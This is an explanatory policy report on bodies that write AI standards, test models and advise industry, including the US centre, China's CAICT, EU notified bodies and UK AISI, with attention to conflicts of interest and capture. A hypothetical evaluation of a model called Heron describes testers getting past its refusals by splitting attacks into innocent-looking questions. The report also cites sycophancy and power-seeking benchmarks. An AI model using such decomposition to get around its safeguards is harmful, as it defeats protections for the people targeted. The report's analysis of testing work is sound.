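# AI Safety Bodies That Write Standards, Test Models and Advise Industry

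## Which bodies write AI standards, test models and advise industry?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the American government's unit for testing advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for all AI. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit is to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. It works with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards, and it leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also represents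 American interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Other governments divide this work differently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, writes standards, tests AI products and advises their makers. In the European Union, member states designate organisations as notified bodies to check certain products against EU law, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department. Role concentration means that one body does at least two of three jobs: writing standards, testing against them, and advising the firms it tests. Defenders of role concentration expect it to make testing faster and better informed,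 while critics expect it to make testers lenient.

The American unit (the US centre for short) started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already describing it as industry's primary point of contact. It took its present name in autumn 2026. The executive branch made these changes. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

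### From a requirement to a test, a result and advice

A standard is a written set of requirements or test methods that becomes binding only when a law or contract refers to it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes a process that industry mostly leads, through consortia and national, regional and international standards bodies. The two largest international bodies typically revise a standard every five years, which is very slow for AI. Fort therefore saw an opening for government institutes, which employ their own specialists. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) distinguishes developing a standard, which means working out good practice and writing it down as guidelines, from setting one, which means turning guidelines into rules that people can act on and that a government can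 often enforce. An institute can develop standards without having the power to set them.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model to the public. Advice is what the tester tells the developer about changing the model or the way it reaches users.

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Heron, and a standard requires Heron to refuse to help users break into computers they do not own. Before anyone can test this, someone has to decide what counts as help, how hard a tester may try to get round a refusal, and how many failures are too many. The writers of the standard choose 500 requests from security specialists, with up to ten attempts at each, and allow Heron to help with at most five, or 1 per cent. The testers run the requests, and Heron gives usable help on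 35, or 7 per cent. Reading the transcripts, they notice that in 28 of those cases they had split the attack into small, innocent-looking questions. They tell the company and suggest a filter that reads whole conversations instead of single messages. After the company installs it, the testers write 500 new requests of the same kind, because the company could have trained Heron on the old ones. This time Heron fails on four, so it meets the standard.

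A different organisation could handle each step. A single body would save time, because the testers would know the purpose of the 1 per cent limit and the company would hear about the weakness at once. But the second test partly tests the testers' own filter, and another failure would embarrass them as well as the company. A body that both tests and advises therefore has a motive to avoid finding another failure. If it also writes the standard, it can act on that motive by discarding awkward requests as unrealistic or raising the limit to 2 per cent. A body that writes standards and advises on them, but leaves testing to others, has a milder version of the problem, since it can rewrite the text that its clients are struggling to satisfy.

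### Evaluation, certification and regulation

An evaluation can end with a result, such as Heron's 7 per cent. Certification goes further, because a body states in writing that a product meets set requirements. The procedure used to establish this is called a conformity assessment. Under regulation, the state can also impose the requirements and punish or stop a company that ignores them.

American policy on frontier models, the most capable ones, is limited to evaluation. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under Section 3(c), the scheme cannot be interpreted as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA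 for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a drug off the market, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the order forbids this.

The same order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models cross the threshold for special handling. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported in August that officials had finished the framework but had not settled how to disclose results. A month later the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The US centre's mission covers unclassified evaluations, so little can be inferred about the classified tests from any judgement of the centre's own.

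In car safety, one agency combines more of these powers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards, as Garance Burke of the Associated Press explains in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It both writes the standard and tests against it, with legal force behind it. This arrangement is ordinary enough that combining writing and testing cannot be the whole objection to concentrating roles in one body. Publishing the data also matters, because anyone can compare the crash results with the standard.

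It also matters who the tester works for. Makers who test their own models know them best, but they also want to sell them. Buyers have a reason to be strict because they have to live with a bad purchase. According to NIST, the US centre has an agreement to support evaluation at the point of procurement for the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. A third party is neither maker nor buyer, but it may still depend on one of them for its income. For example, six makers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

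### Conflict of interest, capture and political control

A body has a conflict of interest when its other interests give it a reason to judge wrongly, whether or not it does. An outsider can usually find one in the body's budget, contracts or mission text, or in the careers of its senior staff. The AI Security Institute, for example, discloses that its chief technology officer once led the governance team at OpenAI, and that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. That background helps the institute understand the models, but it is also an interest to declare. A conflict can also push a body towards harshness. The US centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 while serving as the government's contact point for DeepSeek's American competitors, which gave it a reason to be hard on the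 model.

Regulatory capture means that a public body has come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a much wider definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. That definition includes every successful lobbying campaign, even one that corrects a bad rule, so the narrower one is more useful for judging a testing body. Capture does not require bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulated firms often shape rules in subtle ways to suit their business.

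Industry capture is likely in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* gives three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Large firms also promote standards that mirror their own internal practice, which smaller competitors or those with different designs struggle to meet. An outsider could look for such copying, for limits that move after a prominent failure, or for a tester whose results are regularly more lenient than other testers' results on the same models. Comparing testers is the most informative of these checks but also the hardest. If only one body had access to Heron before release, an outsider couldn't tell whether the model deserved to pass or the tester was lenient.

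Political control means a government steering what its own testing body examines, finds or publishes. Its outward signs are new reporting lines, sudden dismissals and unexplained silence. In October 2026, Reuters (2026) relayed a report, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the US centre to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, ABC News carried the Associated Press account that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These are grounds for suspicion, but they do not show that anyone altered a finding. Critics of the move fear both that the executive will politicise the centre's decisions and that someone will mute its findings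 to please the technology industry. Outsiders cannot tell from a missing report which of these has happened.

### Five kinds of body compared

| Body | Writes standards | Tests | Advises | Promotes the industry | Can block a product | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Yes, through industry committees | Yes | Yes, both firms and its ministry | Yes | No; other authorities decide | The state, and firms through fees |
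| EU notified bodies | No official role | Yes, against EU requirements | Not where consultancy would conflict with testing | No | Yes, by refusing a certificate that the law demands | The maker of the product |
| EU AI Office | Oversees codes and standards that others help write | Yes, general-purpose models | Yes, on how to comply | Yes | Yes, through the Commission's powers over general-purpose models | EU budget |
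| US centre | Helps industry write voluntary ones; issues guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes, abroad | No | Federal budget, $10 million a year |
| UK AISI | Publishes methods and tools, but does not set standards | Yes | Yes | Not in its stated mission | No | UK government, £66 million a year |

The rows describe different kinds of body, so an argument about one seldom applies to another. Article 31 of the EU AI Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that conflicts with their testing, and the bodies in the other rows face no equivalent ban. Notified bodies also examine particular high-risk products, such as some medical devices that contain AI, not general-purpose models like Heron. A lenient notified body can let a product reach the market that a strict one would have kept off it. Developers are free to release a model whatever the US centre or UK AISI finds, so leniency there does harm by misleading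 people who rely on the result, including ministers, government buyers and the developer's own safety staff.

These bodies also advise industry in different ways. UK AISI says that it works with leading companies to make their systems safer and more secure, and supports their safety-related decisions. It does not charge for this help, so blunt advice would not lose it any fees, though it could lose it access. The AI Office explains legal duties that it will later enforce. Araujo and colleagues expected companies that follow its code of practice to be presumed compliant, and others to face a heavier burden of proof, so companies have reason to follow its guidance even where it is formally voluntary.

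The promotion column needs the most care. A dual mandate is a legal duty both to promote an industry and to police it. The US centre has only part of a dual mandate. It defends American companies against foreign rules and works for American dominance of international AI standards, but it does not police anyone. Its parent department is more focused on promotion. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new Commerce Department centre that is to be the main national gateway for exporting American AI.

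### The first wave of AI safety institutes

The British and American institutes date from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Japan set up its own in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues treated these three as a first wave of small, technical government offices with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, which led to research, standards and cooperation. By 2024 Britain had committed about £100 million up to 2030, and the United States $10 million for 2024/25. Only the British institute had by then published substantial work on actual evaluations.

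Because the offices had no regulatory powers, they avoided much of the bureaucracy and politics of regulation, and they could move fast and recruit well-known researchers. But without those powers, they could also see unreleased models only if companies agreed to show them. Governments had some leverage, since a company that refused might invite stricter law.

This dependence led to early concerns about regulatory capture. Araujo and colleagues called the close relationship essential to the work but described two worries that others had raised. Officials who rely on companies might oversee them less firmly, especially where the oversight rests on voluntary commitments that the companies devised. A voluntary arrangement that works might also reduce support for binding rules. Araujo and colleagues gave no example of a company softening a test, but in 2024 there were few published results to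 check. They thought government ownership probably gave the institutes some protection that an industry-run tester would lack.

They suggested transparency as a remedy, along with leaving regulation to other agencies. They acknowledged that putting technical experts and regulators in one agency could produce sounder rules. The EU AI Office comes closest to that design. The two oldest institutes have since diverged on transparency. UK AISI continues to publish research and testing tools. The US centre still issues draft guidance, including a document on evaluation that is open for comment until February 2027, but it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform by August 2026, when Congress began asking why.

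## How does China's telecom research academy hold all three roles?

CAICT, formerly called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, worked on telecommunications before it took up AI. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes and regulates China's telecom, electronics and software industries. New America's *Profile* (2018) calls it low-key but very influential. Its experts contribute to legislation such as the Cybersecurity Law, and its leaders explain the ministry's views in articles and at industry conferences. Unlike the British and American institutes, it already had laboratories, seats on standards committees and long relationships with companies when it started working on AI safety.

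CAICT's work on 5G followed a pattern that it later applied to AI. In the late 2010s Chinese ministries ran trials to certify that 5G equipment met performance and technical standards. MIIT oversaw the trials. CAICT was a key technical certifier, and it did this work within the IMT-2020 Promotion Group, which MIIT and two other central agencies had set up to develop 5G. CAICT also helped to oversee industry alliances, according to New America, and was one of the outside technical organisations that could take part in government security reviews of network products.

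Telecom equipment is easier to certify than AI, at least for performance. A base station has to exchange signals with other makers' phones, so if it were certified too leniently, calls would probably drop. Nobody has a comparable check on whether a model refuses enough harmful requests. Whoever writes and runs an AI safety test therefore has much more discretion, and under the arrangement used in telecom, one academy has all of it.

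### Standards drafted with the companies

MIIT set up its AI Standardization Technical Committee, known as MIIT/TC1, in December 2024. CAICT runs the secretariat, which organises the committee's work and moves drafts along. The committee's remit includes model evaluation, large language models and AI risk management. According to TechNode, the 41 founding members included managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, as well as experts from the AI company SenseTime, the robot maker Unitree and Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group. Some of the companies whose models CAICT tests therefore help decide how such tests should work.

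The committee grew from over 800 member organisations at the end of 2025 to over 1,000 by April 2026. That month its secretary-general, Wei Kai, reported that it had issued 23 sector standards, which a ministry approves for its own industries, and had another 261 in preparation or early research. These figures come from SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards work. A committee of the China Communications Standards Association does much of the early research and passes mature drafts to MIIT/TC1. The association's chairman, Wen Ku, is also an adviser to MIIT/TC1.

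One recent product is a standard on managing AI risks, YD/T 7173-2026. 宋 (2026) reports in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* that CAICT drafted it with 22 universities, institutes and technology companies. MIIT approved it in July 2026 and it took effect on 1 November. The "/T" in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory. Under the standard, developers and users of AI systems should grade each risk as severe, high, medium or low. A small financial loss or some damage to an organisation's reputation counts as low, while a shutdown of critical business or a leak of key data counts as severe. Both examples measure harm to organisations, which suits a company's risk department better than the public. The standard also calls for an audit mechanism that lets someone independent verify how a system runs.

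CAICT's three roles fit together closely in the work of one of its laboratories, CTTL Terminal Labs. The laboratory drafted a standard on AI security in phones and other devices, which an industry working group discussed in Yichang in April 2026 at a meeting hosted by the video company Kuaishou. CAICT reports that experts from Honor, OPPO, vivo, ZTE, Apple, Samsung, Tencent and other companies commented on the draft, including on how to balance security requirements with user experience. The laboratory promised to improve the requirements and the system for testing against them. Its notice about the meeting ends with two business contacts for enquiries about "AI terminal and agent security technology and evaluation".

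Consulting manufacturers about a draft is normal, and the presence of Apple and Samsung suggests this process was fairly open. But the laboratory that drafts the standard also offers the test. It benefits if many companies want to show they meet the standard, and a requirement that most phones would fail would hurt its testing business, at least at first.

### From registration to certificate

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests it runs on many models, in April 2024. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the wider testing platform, Fangsheng, which checks a model's answers for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". The first benchmark also had categories such as a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are closer to the worries about loss of control that led Britain to set up its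 institute.

Companies can also enter products in CAICT's batch assessments. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes the first batch of 2026. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for tests scheduled for June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. The tests covered AI models, development platforms, applications such as AI smartphones, security tools that use AI, and AI infrastructure. CAICT works with an industry alliance to recruit companies.

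A parallel CAICT round in 2026, on the "skills" that AI agents can use for particular jobs, had a more detailed timetable. GMT8 Press lists a review of the company's documents, followed by technical testing and an expert review, in May and June. The results were due at an industry conference in July.

Shumei Technology, which sells a filter that screens the inputs and outputs of other companies' AI models, passed a test in the second safety batch of 2026. CAICT built a set of text, images, audio and video to test six abilities, including blocking attacks, labelling AI-generated content and sending difficult cases to a human. Shumei received a certificate graded "excellent". Its release, in 中华网's *数美科技通过中国信通院多模态大模型安全审核能力评测* (2026), presents the grade as proof that the product has reached the national standard, and recommends the filter to companies that are choosing one. The release gives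 no scores, so a buyer can't tell how many attacks got through or whether any competitor did better.

CAICT began testing embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, before the standard for those tests was published. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* reports that the standard was ready for approval but still unpublished at the end of December 2025. CAICT's AI institute had already used it for a first round of tests, covering nine real-world scenarios and seven types of machine, and six companies had completed them. Companies on the committee could have seen the test method long before others. Unitree has a seat there, but SESEC does not name the six companies, so it is unclear whether any of them benefited from early access.

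### Published results, mostly without names

CAICT does find serious faults. In July 2025 it released safety results for 15 models that write computer code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Since only four models rated better than medium, at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk. Companies from Alibaba's group sit on the standards committee, and a tester determined to please them would probably not have published these results.

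Outsiders often have to reason indirectly like this because CAICT doesn't name the models in most of its published results, as ChinAI points out. For example, CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced 200 per cent more harmful output when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving. An earlier round of tests covered hallucination, or stating false things as fact, in fifteen models. All of them hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

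Model names would have been especially useful in the latest round, but the published summary leaves them out. 钛媒体's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) summarises a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The 26 models gave in to the user 9.4 per cent of the time on average, and the worst did so 25.5 per cent of the time. Fourteen models were above 10 per cent, eleven were below 5 per cent and only one was in between. With hardly any models near the average, a buyer would want to know which group a given model belonged to.

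DeepSeek's R1 is an exception, and its test produced the best-known result that names a model. CAICT and Ant Group ran the test together and found that 6 per cent of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content risk. Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with DeepSeek's. If that relationship affected the work, it would have given Ant a reason to be hard on R1.

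An outsider can conclude that CAICT's tests can distinguish between models and that it will publish bad news about the industry as a whole. But an outsider can't judge whether CAICT is equally strict with each company without knowing the models' names, the cutoffs between grades and roughly how many entrants fail. With names, someone could compare results for committee members and non-members, or check whether a model rated high risk in one round won a certificate in the next. CAICT may have a decent reason for leaving names out, since companies that expect public embarrassment might stop registering. But companies that do well can advertise their certificates, so the public hears the names of only the successful ones.

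### Advice through an industry alliance

Much of CAICT's contact with companies runs through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which it helps lead. Luong and Arnold (2021) report in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* that a group led by four central government bodies, including MIIT, founded the alliance in October 2017 to carry out the national AI plan. They counted 567 named members, 511 of them companies. The alliance held conferences, trained staff and published white papers. It also helped distribute public money. iDeepWise, the company that won its 2018 medical AI competition, received a prize of 500,000 yuan, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund.

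These details are several years old, but the alliance is still active. At its plenary meeting in Wuhan in April 2026, an MIIT official set out the ministry's priorities, CAICT's president spoke about trends and emerging risks, and Wei Kai reported on the standards committee. More than 300 people attended. A company could learn at one meeting what the ministry was planning, what the next standards would require and what would be tested. SESEC expects the alliance to be a critical link between industry and MIIT.

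CAICT also publishes advice. One of its reports on AI safety governance had four authors, from CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. The risk management standard comes with assessment forms and a checklist that companies can use directly, and CAICT plans to trial it in finance and health care. CAICT also invited companies to join a test of AI customer service platforms, with a deadline of 30 June 2026, and encouraged them to use the requirements both to develop and to evaluate their products.

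This kind of advice does little harm, because every company can read it. The conflict of interest is greater when a tester helps one company fix a product and then retests it, as Heron's testers did. The terminal laboratory's invitation covers security technology as well as evaluation, so it could include such help, but it doesn't show that the laboratory has given any.

### Fees, certification law and registration

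It is hard to say how much CAICT depends on the companies it tests. The terminal laboratory's notice lists no prices, and without prices and customer numbers an outsider cannot work out what CAICT would lose if a large company took its products elsewhere. A small administrative charge would matter little, but if certificate fees paid for a laboratory's staff, its managers would have a strong reason to keep companies coming back.

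Chinese law restricts conflicts of interest in certification. The Regulations on Certification and Accreditation forbid a certification body to have a relationship of interest with an administrative agency, or ties of ownership or management with its clients. They also forbid it to accept funding, or to develop or market products, if doing so might affect its impartiality. CAICT belongs to a ministry, so it would seem to conflict with the first rule. However, the regulations apply only to certification in the legal sense, and CAICT describes its AI safety work as evaluation. Companies that pass still receive a certificate, and customers who see it may not notice the difference.

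A CAICT certificate is also not a licence. Companies that offer certain generative AI services to the Chinese public must register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which is separate from MIIT. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 sets the technical requirements behind that registration. A good result from CAICT may help a company prepare or impress customers, but it does not put a service on the register.

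CAICT's tests could come to matter more. On 29 June 2026 a State Council meeting under Premier Li Qiang called for better rules on testing and certification, which Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) described as preparation "to gate model releases". In September a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) a system in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks. Under such a system a lenient CAICT test could let a dangerous model onto the market, but the spot checks would give someone outside CAICT a chance to catch its mistakes.

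### CESI, TC260 and the safety network

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), also under MIIT, combines standards work with testing too. In September 2026 its laboratory released the results of its first tests of AI firewalls, network security devices that use AI to spot attacks, and Huawei's product passed. According to 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026), the test used a standard from the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, which also co-organised the competition where the results were announced. The article praises the firewall at length and ends with Huawei's plans to keep helping to write industry standards. CAICT's arrangement may therefore be common in China, along with the use of test results as advertising.

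TC260 is a committee that writes standards under the guidance of the internet regulator. It is not fully separate from CAICT, whose experts had seats on its working groups by 2018, but it doesn't have the same interest in attracting companies to a testing programme. Even so, its latest general guide to AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), makes promoting AI innovation and development the first priority. Separating the standards writer from the tester has therefore not removed the aim of promotion.

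CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to the British and American institutes. The network started in February 2025 and mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, but several members do, including CAICT, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025). Members' tests range from checking for content that the government thinks harmful to China's image to checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. The paper adds that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. The network also gives CAICT contact with foreign experts. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion of evaluation and standards in Shanghai, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door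 Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The network has no evident power to check CAICT's results.

### Does answering to a ministry keep CAICT strict?

CAICT arguably has less to fear from its clients than a private tester would. Its managers answer to the ministry, and a company that disliked a result could not have them replaced. The state is also well represented in the alliance's leadership. Luong and Arnold found that government members and state-owned enterprises made up nearly half of its vice-chairs, and thought it reasonable to assume that its activities followed the central government's priorities, possibly more than industry's where the two differed. The unflattering results of 2025 and 2026 are also consistent with CAICT having less to fear from its clients.

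The weakness of the argument is that the ministry wants the industry to grow. At the standards committee's meeting in December 2025, MIIT's chief engineer called for work that was "fast, superior, and strong" and for standards that would drive the AI industry's development. The official who spoke in Wuhan listed safety governance as one of five priorities, alongside applications, computing power and models, the industrial ecosystem and international cooperation. An academy that loyally serves such a ministry may go easy on companies even if none of them asks it to. A different national committee already sets AI standards under China's market regulator, and SESEC sees possible competition between the two committees. MIIT presumably wants companies to adopt its own standards, and a test that most of them fail would not encourage that.

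CAICT answers to a ministry, which also affects what it looks for. Chinese evaluators test for political content, among other things, and a tester can be very strict about that but relaxed about cyberattacks or deception. Readers therefore need to check a low overall risk rating from CAICT category by category. They need to do the same with its published figures for "harmful output", which may include answers that a foreign reader would think harmless.

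Other testers could provide a check. Chinese authorities began building another safety benchmark in July 2026, partly to address data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026). *国家工业信息安全中心启动大模型安全测评基准建设 邀各方共建全维度评测体系* (ITBear, 2026) names the national industrial information security centre as the body behind it. Beijing opened its own testing centre in March (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*, 2026). If one of these rated a model as high risk after CAICT had given it a good grade, the companies and the ministry would have to explain the difference. But the industrial security centre, like CESI, belongs to MIIT, so if both agreed with CAICT, that would be weak evidence that the ministry's aims hadn't influenced their work. Foreign testers don't share those aims and can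 download many Chinese models and test them. But they have their own reasons to be harsh, and they cannot compare their findings with CAICT's while CAICT leaves out the names.

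## How far does EU law keep the roles apart?

In the European Union, different bodies write AI standards, test against them and decide who may test. The AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Private standards organisations work out the details, and notified bodies or the makers check the systems. The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but most of the other high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The best evidence on how notified bodies behave therefore comes from medical devices, which they have certified for decades.

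### A high-risk system on its way to market

Suppose a company builds a camera system that picks banned fans out of a football crowd. The AI Act requires the company to reduce the risks to people's rights to an "acceptable" level, without saying what that level is. A harmonised standard is meant to fill such gaps. The European Commission asks European standards organisations to write one, checks the finished text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that then follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that it can refuse a standard that falls short of the law but cannot interfere in its technical content.

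The standards also affect whether Turnstile needs a notified body. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* says the maker of a biometric system, which recognises people by their bodies or faces, may assess it without outside help if the maker has applied the harmonised standards. If the standards do not exist, or the maker has applied only some of them, the maker must go to a notified body. By February 2026 the Commission had not published a reference to any AI Act standard. Each reference it publishes will make it easier for these makers to do without a notified body, so testing firms have a small commercial reason to prefer late or incomplete standards.

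| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The maker | Nobody; no outsider takes part |
| Biometric system, standards fully applied | The maker or a notified body | The maker |
| Biometric system, standards missing or partly applied | A notified body | The maker |
| The same, for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | A market surveillance authority | The law |
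| AI in a medical device or similar product | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | The maker |
| High-risk system under the AI Office's supervision that needs outside assessment | A notified body acting for the Commission | The Commission |

Most high-risk systems are in the first row. Their makers write the documentation, check it and declare that the systems comply, so for these systems the law does not separate the tester from the firm being tested.

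The notified body that assesses a medical device usually also assesses the AI in it. The Digital Omnibus lets these bodies assess the AI before they are designated under the AI Act, as long as the authorities have already checked their independence, integrity and competence. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

### Who sits on the standards committee?

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the committee has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries. They join through national standards bodies, and the committee's online platform shows only which body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

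For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society groups. Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives came from American firms, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

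The Commission told the campaigners that industry was still in the majority. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The campaigners identified fewer than half of the committee's experts, and their count may include too many consultants, who may be especially keen to mention such work on LinkedIn. But some of the questionnaire's "independents" may also be consultants. Settling whether industry has a majority would require a list of the experts' names and employers.

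Even a full list might miss coordination between members. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them. But large companies don't run everything, since a body that represents small businesses leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

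Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the process to the European Ombudsman (2026), who closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not show that the committee is balanced.

### What Articles 28 and 31 forbid

The main rules on independence are in *Article 31*, on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site. Paragraph 4 requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Under paragraph 5, the body, its top management and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do anything that might conflict with their independent judgement, "in particular" consultancy. If Turnstile failed because it misidentified women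 more often than men, the notified body could report the failure but could not sell the company a plan for fixing it.

Paragraph 6 requires documented procedures that protect impartiality throughout the organisation. Paragraph 7 requires staff, committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors to keep what they learn confidential. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to compare how strict notified bodies are. The authority that designates them can still see the information.

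Each member state has at least one such notifying authority, bound by the rules reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 28 Notifying Authorities*. Paragraph 3 requires the authority to avoid conflicts of interest with the bodies it designates. Under paragraph 4, the officials who assess an applicant cannot also decide whether to designate it. Paragraph 5 forbids the authority to do the work of a notified body or to offer consultancy on a commercial or competitive basis. Article 70 still allows national authorities to give guidance on the AI Act, especially to smaller companies.

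### Committees, sister companies and fees

These articles keep testing and advice fairly well apart, but they do much less to separate testing from writing standards. Article 31(12) requires notified bodies to take part in European standards organisations, be represented in them, or at least keep up with the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found two people from DEKRA, a German testing and certification group, on JTC 21. Testers know which requirements they can measure, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards. But testers can also argue for methods that their own laboratories already sell.

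The ban on consultancy covers the notified body, its top management and its assessors, but it does not name other companies in the same corporate group, whereas the confidentiality rule extends to subsidiaries and "any associated body". A notifying authority could still decide that a sister company's consultancy contract threatens the notified body's impartiality, or it could accept separate staff and accounts as enough. Article 31 does not mention training either. Medical device law allows notified bodies to offer general training but not training about a particular client's product.

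The largest gap is that the company chooses and pays its notified body. Turnstile's maker may go to any notified body with the right designation, in any member state. If one has a reputation for asking for more tests, the maker can try another. A notified body therefore has to weigh any refusal against the fees it could lose from that client and from others who hear about it.

The Digital Omnibus changes this for a small group of systems. The AI Office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, its maker applies to the Commission, which must assign the assessment to a notified body. The maker still pays that body directly but no longer chooses it. The change will mostly affect biometric systems.

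### BSI as standards body, tester and lobbyist

BSI combines more of these roles than most testing groups. It is Britain's national standards body and can send experts to European committees because it is still a member of CEN and CENELEC. Its Dutch company is an EU notified body. The group also sells training and consultancy, but its policy is not to certify a management system that another part of the group has advised on.

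While legislators were working on the Digital Omnibus, BSI (2026) published a position paper, *BSI Group recommendations for the AI omnibus*. The paper ends with an invitation to companies that are starting certification: "we can guide you through the process". Explaining the procedure is ordinary service, but telling a company what an assessor needs to see can easily lead to telling it how to produce that.

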